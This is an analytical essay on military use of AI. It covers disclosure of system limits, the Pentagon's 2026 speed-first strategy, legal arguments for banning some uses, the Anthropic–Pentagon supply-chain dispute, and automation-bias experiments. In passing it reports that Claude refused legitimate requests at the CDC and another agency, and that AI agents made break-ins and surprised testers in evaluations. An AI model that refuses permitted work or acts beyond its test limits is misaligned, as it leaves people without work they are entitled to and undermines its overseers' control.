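An enemy who learned that Heron had never been tested in snow would move his launchers when it snowed. Companies fear that disclosure would help competitors copy their models. The commercial worry is easier to address, because error rates don't reveal how a model works inside. Commanders have no use for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and OMB's guidance advises agencies not to make vendors disclose them.

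Military secrecy is harder to reconcile with the duty. Makers owe the account to users, not to the public, so they can classify a card and give it to people with the right clearance. But Maven has so many users that a card they can all read is likely to leak, and a card that only a few can read won't help the analyst who confirms the targets. Secrecy also hinders outside critics. Wood and colleagues had to rely partly on educated guesses about military systems because so much of their design is classified. An armed force that keeps its cards secret therefore needs its own independent testers to challenge what makers put in them.

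The objection that nobody will read the documents is a strong one. System cards for commercial models can run to hundreds of pages, and written warnings that stayed in the files did not stop officials from launching Challenger. Supporters of disclosure can answer that a maker has to get the information to the person deciding, at the time of the decision. Heron's software could display "dusk: about 1 flag in 8 is right here" beside the yellow box, using the unit's estimate of the local base rate. The commander could be required to sign the list of untested conditions before authorising the tool. People learn to ignore warnings that appear all the time, so experiments would need to test whether these measures change what people do.

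Sometimes the makers don't know the limits themselves. Van de Poel considers this a basic difficulty for informed consent, since the information a rational person would need may not exist yet. A maker can also be wrong about its own system even after an investigation, as Anthropic was when it first explained its models' break-ins. And a company can't test a detector on secret imagery it has never seen, or against an enemy's newest decoys.

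A maker can still say what it hasn't tested, which is why the line about snow on Heron's card is useful. But it can list only conditions someone has thought of. A duty to disclose known limits can also discourage testing, because a company that tests less has less bad news to report. Buyers can counter this by specifying the tests in the contract, including terrain, weather and number of attempts, and by leaving blank results visible on the card.

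Other limits will emerge only after a unit starts using the system. The maker will learn of them only if units report them, and other units will hear of them only if the maker or the armed force passes the reports on. Full disclosure before delivery is therefore not enough for a system whose surroundings keep changing. Users have to add to the account, because until they do, some of them will be working with a system that has unknown limits.

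## The view that forces should field AI quickly and learn its limits in use

If some limits emerge only after a unit starts using a system, a force could field systems early and find those limits in use. This is roughly the Pentagon's policy. Its supporters accept that AI makes mistakes, but argue that delay also leads to deaths and that people make many mistakes without AI.

### What waiting costs

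Suppose enemy guns fire a salvo and move off within four minutes. A force that needs ten minutes to find them, choose a weapon and approve a strike will hit empty ground. If software cuts that time to three minutes, the force can hit the guns before they move and stop the next salvo. An opponent who gets such software first has the same advantage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

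Speed can also get information to people who need it. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command told Congress that his troops used AI during the Iran war to convert top secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds, AP reports. That made the intelligence easier to share with drone operators.

Delaying a useful system for more testing can therefore lead to deaths. If a system that warns soldiers of incoming drones would save two lives a month, six more months of testing would mean 12 deaths it could have prevented. The delay is worthwhile only if the tests would find faults that would otherwise kill more than 12 people before users noticed and corrected them. The case for speed is strongest where users learn quickly. It is weaker for targeting tools, because the people a fault would kill are often not the soldiers who benefit from an early release.

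Faster software also helps only if analysis is the slow step. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports retired General Michael Kurilla's view that the ability to gather and analyse data limited the pace of US operations in Afghanistan in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Retired Lt. Gen. David Deptula, who led air operations there in the early years, also likes AI tools for targeting staff. But he told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, that policy restrictions, rather than a lack of intelligence or technology, had held back decisions in his time.

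### How often people get it wrong

Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, argues that AI could reduce target misidentification, the biggest cause of unintended attacks. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), he cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. He adds that human operators made most of these errors.

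Work's wording closely matches a study by the research centre CNA (2018), which is probably his source. CNA counted casualties as misidentification when US forces attacked civilians they mistook for military targets. It distinguished these from collateral damage, in which an attack on a real military target also harms civilians nearby. CNA gives neither the number of cases nor the years behind the figure.

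Its examples show how such mistakes happen. In Kunar in 2011, soldiers whose post had been attacked daily for a week saw people who seemed to be digging on a ridge, one with what looked like a weapon. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the soldiers' attack killed one and wounded four. In Uruzgan in 2010, analysts watching drone video told the drone's crew that children were with a group of vehicles. The crew did not tell the troops on the ground, and the helicopter attack that followed caused 23 civilian casualties.

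These cases show that a human decision is not enough to protect civilians. But the Afghanistan figure of "about half" is a share of casualties, not an error rate, so it can't be compared with the false alarm rate of an image detector. An error rate also depends on how many targets troops identified. A hundred mistaken attacks would be a 1% error rate for 10,000 identifications and 0.01% for a million. A fair comparison would test people alone, the software alone and people using the software on the same cases.

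The same war also complicates the argument for speed. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan made some decisions at an earlier stage. Planners placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for heavy weapons, and units watched an area to learn what normal civilian life looked like there. Civilian casualties fell, and CNA found no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in friendly casualties. However, the force was fighting insurgents, and an army under attack from a large state may not have time to watch an area first.

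If human error is a reason to field AI, it mainly supports fielding AI that catches those errors. A tool that only produces targets faster could give people more chances to make them. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on several thousand incidents and proposes tools that would warn a crew when civilians enter the target area, when the crew is no longer following the original vehicle, or when a building is marked with a red cross. Lewis and Ilachinski saw no armed forces choosing equipment for how well it protects civilians.

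### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made speed official policy on 9 January 2026, in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon. He wrote that "speed wins" and told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. The main provisions for users are:

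- The department must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. This is a primary criterion when it buys models.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The obstacles Hegseth wants to eliminate include some testing and certification rules, and the Pentagon had already cut its testing staff.
- GenAI.mil, the chatbot portal, gives three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models, at all classification levels.
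- Small teams put AI in operators' hands, collect feedback "within days not years" and send out updates.
- Contracts for AI must permit "any lawful use", which rules out makers' usage restrictions on lawful military work.

Hegseth also ordered metrics for how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects the mission. Funding will depend mainly on use and mission impact. Mission impact could include errors, but he did not ask for error counts or a shared register of failures. A chatbot that everyone trusts too much would score well on use. Exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a funding review, which could discourage units from practising without it.

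In practice, the Pentagon has moved more slowly. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT reached the portal at the end of August after months of security testing. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department also missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority projects. Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of old barriers but argue that rushing evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust and bypass a model when nobody has worked out where it fails.

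Access has still spread quickly. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said it had 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). By late September, GenAI.mil had drawn over 2 million users in a single week. Another official gave a total of 1.7 million that month, but that figure may have been out of date, since Kelley (2026) had reported almost the same number in early July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

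Michael also said that the 1.5 million used AI every day, which is hard to believe. Over 1.6 million people entered "tens of millions" of prompts in the portal's first six months, according to a June notice from the Department of War (2026). Even 100 million prompts would be about 63 per person, or two or three a week. Many of these users may have too little experience to know how the tool fails. Sources told DefenseScoop in December 2025 that the Pentagon had launched the portal before issuing comprehensive guides or offering formal training.

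The leadership responds to concerns about errors by saying that people stay in charge. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. But an operator who receives a new model every few months may have to answer for faults that nobody has had time to find. Work, who favours more autonomy in weapons, also wants anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to know enough about how it is expected to perform.

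### What learning in use requires

A force learns from an error only if people notice it, record it, share it with other users, and correct the software or the way they use it. If each step works for 80% of the errors that reach it, the force corrects about 41% of all errors. If people notice only 10% of errors and the other three steps still work at 80%, the figure falls to about 5%. Even if those three steps worked perfectly, the force would correct only 10%.

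Logistics is a good place to learn. Suppose software forecasts that a helicopter unit will need 40 filters next month, but the unit uses them at a rate of 55 a month and runs out after about 22 days. A mechanic notices, the stock system records the shortage, other units can see it in the shared data, and planners raise the next forecast. If the forecast is too high, the next stock count reveals the surplus. A shortage may ground a few aircraft, but it is unlikely to kill anyone. After a year, the unit can compare 12 forecasts with what it used.

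Some logistics errors take much longer to appear. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies US forces, takes two to five years to get some weapon parts to the troops, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). If the agency replaced its forecasting model every six months, it would go through four to ten versions before a part ordered using the first version's forecast arrived.

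In office work, users can see how much time AI saves long before they know whether the result is right. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, which builds tools alongside the people who use them, cut one reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Michael says AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. But Rogelberg (2026) notes in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that it is still unclear whether such work is any good.

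Suppose a targeting tool labels a lorry carrying pipes as a missile launcher. An analyst confirms the label, and an aircraft destroys the lorry. Video shows a burning vehicle and nobody visits the site, so the unit records "launcher destroyed". Other units may then hear that the tool works well. If the maker later trains the software on confirmed strikes, the training will reinforce the error.

The record can mislead even if the unit investigates some strikes. Suppose it hits the wrong object in 20 of 100 strikes and investigates ten at random. On average, it will find two errors. If it counts the other 90 strikes as correct, the tool will appear to be 98% accurate, when the true figure is 80%. The ten investigations alone would give roughly the right rate, but with a wide margin of error. To learn from strikes, a force has to investigate a random selection, including ones that look successful.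 Work wants commanders to investigate every unintended attack on civilians, but they can investigate only the attacks they are told about.

In Kunar, the district police reported the casualties within an hour. In Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wore. A force that bombs enemy territory from a distance, at the pace of the 2026 strikes on Iran, has no friendly police to report casualties and may have nobody watching closely.

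Frequent updates correct known errors sooner, but they also leave less time to find rare ones. A unit that checks 300 outputs and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At ten checks a day, that takes a month, and a new model with different faults may then replace the one the unit checked.

Forces can also fail to share what they learn. US forces in Iraq changed their guidance and tactics in 2005 to reduce shootings of civilians at checkpoints and near convoys, but CNA found that they did not carry these changes over to Afghanistan, where the same problems were occurring. The Pentagon's council for sharing responsible AI practices did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to the GAO report described in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials in four parts of the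 department said that during this gap they had faced problems that more collaboration could have helped with. The office responsible for the council had filled only three of its ten responsible AI posts by February 2026.

### Caution inside the forces

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a special forces conference in Tampa in May 2026 that troops must be "very careful" about using AI for lethal force, though he can imagine it choosing targets in future. He said people need confidence that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". The command's top enlisted official, Sgt. Maj. Andrew Krogman, described a more modest use, in which AI takes over administrative tasks. Its acquisition chief, Melissa Johnson, said the aim was to enhance operators' judgment, not to replace it.

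When AP asked about Bradley's remarks, an unnamed Pentagon official said the department was building "functional battlefield tools" to help troops find and strike targets faster. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared the current approach to sprinting with scissors. Helen Toner of CSET thinks the military is more cautious with new technology than the public realizes, because commanders want to avoid hitting the wrong target as well as to win.

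Bradley's standard is difficult to meet by learning in use, since the first strikes would take place before anyone had the confidence he asks for. A unit could instead run a new targeting tool alongside human analysts for some weeks without acting on its output, and compare its labels with carefully checked ones before its mistakes could kill anyone. Supporters of fast fielding can object that this takes up scarce analysts and delays the benefits, and that an enemy may not try to deceive the tool until it affects the fighting. These objections are serious for a system that warns of incoming drones, where each week of delay leads to deaths, but weaker for a tool that adds targets to a list when the force already has more than it can check.

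## The view that some uses should be ruled out because users cannot know enough

Training, disclosure and cautious trials can all add to what a commander knows about a system. Supporters of the most restrictive view think that for some uses she will still know too little, so armed forces should give up those uses. Their argument has four steps:

1. The law allows an attack only if the people who order it have judged its expected effects.
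2. They cannot make that judgment without foreseeing, at least roughly, what the weapon or tool will do.
3. For some systems in some settings, nobody can foresee this.
4. Forces should therefore not use those systems in those settings.

The best-known version of this view comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, it asked states to ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it objects on ethical grounds to letting machines decide who dies. This second ban would therefore apply even to a perfectly predictable weapon. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommended limits on targets, area, duration and use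 near civilians. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the ICRC still called such weapons "unpredictable", unlike a bullet, which has a distinct trajectory.

### What Article 57 requires

The first premise has a firm basis in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must call it off if it becomes clear that the target is not military. "Feasible" means roughly what is practically possible at the time, so a commander with four minutes can check less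 than one with four days.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Even so, Lyngaas reports that US commanders are legally responsible for minimising civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use. Beyond that, the law sets no explicit limit on where forces may use AI in targeting. The premise doesn't cover software that forecasts spare parts or drafts reports. Lawyers disagree about which cyber operations count as attacks.

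The argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for decision support systems. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) illustrates this with an example in which software flags an unarmed man as a threat. If a person must decide what happens next, she can look at the video, see that he has no weapon and leave him alone. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon, the weapon may kill him, possibly while out of radio range of anyone who could stop it.

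A decision support system raises the same problem when the operator has no time to check its output or nothing to check it against. Gary Corn, the former military legal adviser, told Lyngaas that investigators looking into a mistaken strike, such as the one on an Iranian school, would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI used to produce it.

### How much a commander has to foresee

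The second premise is too strong if it requires users to predict every result. An artillery officer can't say where the next shell will land, but she knows how widely shells scatter. A company commander can't predict which soldier will panic. The law lets both fight because they can make a reasonable estimate of what might happen.

Supporters of exclusion can reply that software fails differently from people. Suppose 500 soldiers each have a 1% chance of firing on a civilian car, and their mistakes are independent. On average five soldiers will fire, and there will almost never be more than 15 who do. Suppose instead that 500 drones run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that the day's conditions trigger a fault that makes every drone fire on a civilian car. The average is still five, but all 500 drones fire when the fault occurs. Soldiers can also question a strange order, and a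 court can punish them.

The laws of war already exclude some weapons for a similar reason. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects attackers cannot limit as the Protocol requires. A moderate version of the second premise therefore holds. A commander doesn't need to predict each shot, but she needs a reasonable estimate of how often the system will fail, how much harm it will do, and whether many copies will fail at once.

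### When nobody can make the estimate

Testers can measure how often an opaque system fails, as they can with an explosives-detection dog, so the common argument that AI is a black box is not enough to support the third premise. The premise is more convincing when the setting is unlike anything in the tests, when an enemy is trying to deceive the system, or when updates arrive faster than testers can evaluate them. It is also convincing for cyber agents because they can choose from a huge range of actions. In 2026, both AISI and Anthropic were surprised by what agents did in their own tests.

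Tight limits on use can help a commander judge the risk even when the error rate is unknown. Suppose she releases 20 single-use drones to hunt missile boats in a patch of sea where there are three fishing boats. However bad the software is, it can wrongly hit at most three boats. Then suppose she releases 20 similar drones to hunt missile launchers in a city with 5,000 civilian vehicles, and her best information is that they mistake between 0.1% and 5% of vehicles for launchers. If they inspect every vehicle, she should expect between five and 20 wrong attacks, with 20 being the most the drones can make. She can defend a judgment about the first attack but not the second. The argument that users cannot know enough therefore supports ruling out particular uses more than whole types of system.

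The argument that users cannot know enough also supports a ban only while that remains true. Tests in 2028 may establish what nobody could foresee in 2026, so a permanent ban needs another argument, such as the ICRC's ethical objection.

Another objection to the fourth step is that people can also die because a system wasn't used. If missiles arrive too fast for people to respond, a ship without automatic defences may sink. This is a good reason to allow automatic defence against missiles, where the commander can usually expect little harm to civilians, but not to release drones over a city. Article 57 requires her to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which she can't do if she can't estimate the harm.

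### Who answers for the deaths

Some philosophers object to such weapons because nobody could fairly be blamed for what they do. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that people are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control it, but neither the maker nor the operator can predict and control a machine that learns as it operates. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

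In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths, and that using autonomous weapons is therefore unethical. He imagined an autonomous aircraft bombing soldiers who had clearly surrendered. The programmers can say they warned the buyer about such mistakes, the commander can say the machine chose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. His example also shows that a maker who explains every limit passes much of the responsibility to the commander.

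But the commander's excuse is weak. If she knew that nobody could foresee what the weapon would do, she was reckless to release it. If thorough tests had shown that it was reliable and it failed anyway, the deaths are an accident, as when a well-made shell goes astray. The hardest cases are those in which several people each made a small mistake and none did anything bad enough to answer for 20 deaths. For example, a tester might not have tried the weapon in snow, a contracting officer might have left out a caveat, and the maker might have changed the model without telling the unit.

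Wood and Rebera argue that when AI takes over a task, responsibility can move from one person to another but never disappears, because machines take over only the work. Someone still has to manage that shift. Whether it is fair to blame the person who ends up responsible depends mostly on what she could have known. Responsibility gaps therefore add little to the case for exclusion unless the third premise is true.

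### Practical judgment and opaque systems

In a July 2026 paper, Wood and Rebera accept much of the case for exclusion. They agree that opacity can make a system unpredictable, and that a person in or on the loop may lack the knowledge, time or attention to intervene. They think commanders should by default not use opaque systems, and should never use one without a minimal understanding of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how serious those could be. They also doubt that software can detect everything that matters morally. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason to spare him, such as the fact that he is bathing.

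Wood and Rebera deny that opacity alone makes responsible use impossible. They think experienced people, who often judge well without following explicit rules, can apply this skill to the machine itself. An operator can get to know a system as an animal handler gets to know an animal, by learning the signs that it is near the limits of its abilities. Explanations from the software may help, but they can't replace this familiarity.

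Their test for using an opaque system treats judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. In their example, a commander watches an adversary mobilise. She can cope for now, but not if the enemy opens another front or begins sabotage behind her lines. Her staff are equally stretched, and simpler software can't relieve her enough. She may then let opaque software analyse some of the surveillance data, or let interceptors launch when preset conditions are met. She could even hand over the whole targeting process, but only for a limited set of targets, such as incoming missiles and drones. The less she understands a system, the more tightly she should limit where and for how long it operates. If she lacks the character to judge her own limits, her superior should take the decision from her.

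Wood and Rebera's argument is philosophical, and they do not test whether commanders can do what it requires. A tired commander may be bad at noticing how tired she is. Wood and Rebera also say that someone who delegated tasks should have almost no judgment left at the end of the mission or day, because otherwise she delegated too much. A commander who followed that advice would have little judgment left for a surprise attack late in the day.

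Getting to know a system also takes time and feedback, which a unit that bombs distant targets may not get. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that makers may replace a model within weeks, before anyone can fully review it. They also know of no sure way to keep people who always delegate a task first from losing the skill to do it.

Even so, Wood and Rebera, like the ICRC, would forbid use by someone who doesn't understand what a system might do. But the ICRC wants states to settle the worst cases in advance by law, while Wood and Rebera leave more to the commander's judgment at the time of use.

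### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over who may rule out a use of AI. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's version of the usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

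In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it mainly argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address, though it also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. The restriction on weapons therefore depends more directly on a claim about reliability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon in January that the company's proposals came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

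On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called the concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws.

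Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | March: blocked the government's actions for the time being | April: refused to suspend the designation |
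| Main ruling | 27 August: illegal | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Present effect | Permanent injunction against this designation | Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its supply chain |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

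The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a potential Pentagon operation would break the terms of use. Lin's ruling describes how the commercial version of Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and how Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

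The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the law in her case, but held that the law in the appeal was broader and required no hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law in the appeal also required malicious intent.

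On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

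### Is it reliable enough, and who decides?

Neither court ruled on whether Claude is reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic's best argument is that it has tested the model and seen failures that no buyer has seen. A company also has little commercial reason to tell a large customer that its product isn't good enough.

The Pentagon's best answer is that a maker's tests can't settle whether a model is reliable enough for a military use. Government testers might find that Claude works well in a narrow role that Anthropic never tested, such as striking warships far from civilian shipping. The reliability required also depends on the harm of missing a target, which commanders know more about than a software company does.

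The Pentagon can argue that authority over military uses belongs with elected leaders and the commanders under them, because they answer for how the country fights, while a company answers to its owners. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) warns of operational uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. If the company and a commander interpret a restriction differently, they may discover the disagreement during an operation.

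Anthropic's side can reply that declining some work does not amount to commanding the armed forces. The restrictions were in the contract from the start, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that its ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

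Whether Claude is reliable enough to control weapons is a separate question from who should decide. Claude may be too unreliable even if the decision belongs to the Pentagon, and a win for Anthropic in court would not prove that Claude is unreliable. Two of the appeals judges came close to mixing the questions at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". If unpredictability makes a supplier a risk, the same concern applies to other large language models. Unpredictability is a reason to test all of them, and it also supports Anthropic's claim that some uses are premature.

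The Pentagon and Anthropic may have disagreed less about the uses than about whether a contract should restrict them. In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local radio station. But the Pentagon can change its policy on its own, while it needs Anthropic's agreement to change a contract. Even a contract restricts only one supplier, so ruling out a use altogether would take a law.

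### Turning limits into law

Congress could settle the question of authority by banning a use itself. A statutory ban would apply to every supplier, and it would narrow contracts that permit "any lawful use", because the banned use would no longer be lawful. The ban could expire once independent tests met a stated standard, which would fit the argument that users do not know enough. Existing policy is looser, since Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force without defining "appropriate".

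In October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include such limits in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy.

UN talks in November 2026 ended without an agreement to negotiate binding rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed the negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks took place under a convention on conventional weapons whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

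Russia led the opposition, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage. Britain, France and Germany were among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. The conference settled for two more years of work on a possible accord by 2028, which may not be legally binding.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but the treaty would not bind countries that refused to join. The proposal also concerned weapons that kill without human control, so a treaty based on it might not cover a platform such as Maven as long as a person approves each target, even if that person knows little about the software.

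## Whether training, experience and explanations lead people to rely on AI correctly

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, which became a model for many later experiments. Students flew a simulated aircraft and watched a set of gauges. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and told them when to act. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to report a problem, students who had the computer responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students usually followed the recommendation, even though the gauges contradicted it.

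Researchers still measure automation bias by these two kinds of mistake. An analyst makes an error of omission if she misses a launcher because the software drew no box around it. She makes an error of commission if she confirms a box even though the picture shows it is wrong.

Professional experience does not always prevent people from relying too much on automation. In another simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut off an engine did so. The same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced the engine to idle. How much people say they trust a machine may therefore not predict how they will use it.

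### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. Their 9,000 participants came from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person judged whether the aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or enemy by the shape of their wings and tails. They had 7 or 10 seconds per picture. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer.

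The table shows how often people changed their answer after AI advice, as estimated by a statistical model. "Background" combines the other three measures.

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience of using AI or programming | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with about an average background in AI, who knew a little about it, were the easiest to sway. Only those who knew a lot were harder to sway than complete beginners. A short introductory course could therefore make some users more suggestible.

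The curve is weaker evidence about mistakes, because changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong count the same. Only 25 participants fully answered both knowledge questions, so the upper end of the curve is also based on few people. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, those with more AI background made better use of the AI's corrections, and their accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 70%.

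Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice picture wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every practice picture right. An analyst who can recognise a launcher without help has a better basis for disagreeing with the software, regardless of how much she knows about AI.

### The West Point comparison

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to cadets training as officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

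The main result comes from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of these rounds (margin of error 4.4 to 12.1%) and the public in 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3%), so the margins don't overlap. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. The paper also gives rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower because they are shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

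Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The label did not indicate accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, though looking for evidence of testing is a good habit. A vendor's unfounded claim of thorough testing might mislead a trained officer more than a civilian.

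The results on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report nearly equal rates for cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%), and conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. But they counted anyone who kept the same answer after receiving correct advice. The 702 members of the public each had five easy rounds, about 45% of them with AI advice, for a total of roughly 1,580 advised rounds. The paper's total is 1,592, so it must include people who had already answered correctly. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a first answer could also explain why someone didn't switch.

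It is also uncertain whether training caused the cadets' advantage, because West Point selects its students and the experiment had no untrained cadets for comparison. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52% and guessing would give 50%. Adjusting for practice scores may not remove all of that difference in skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues think the difference in timing matters little because the task has not changed, but the cadets could have learned some caution from three years of using fallible chatbots.

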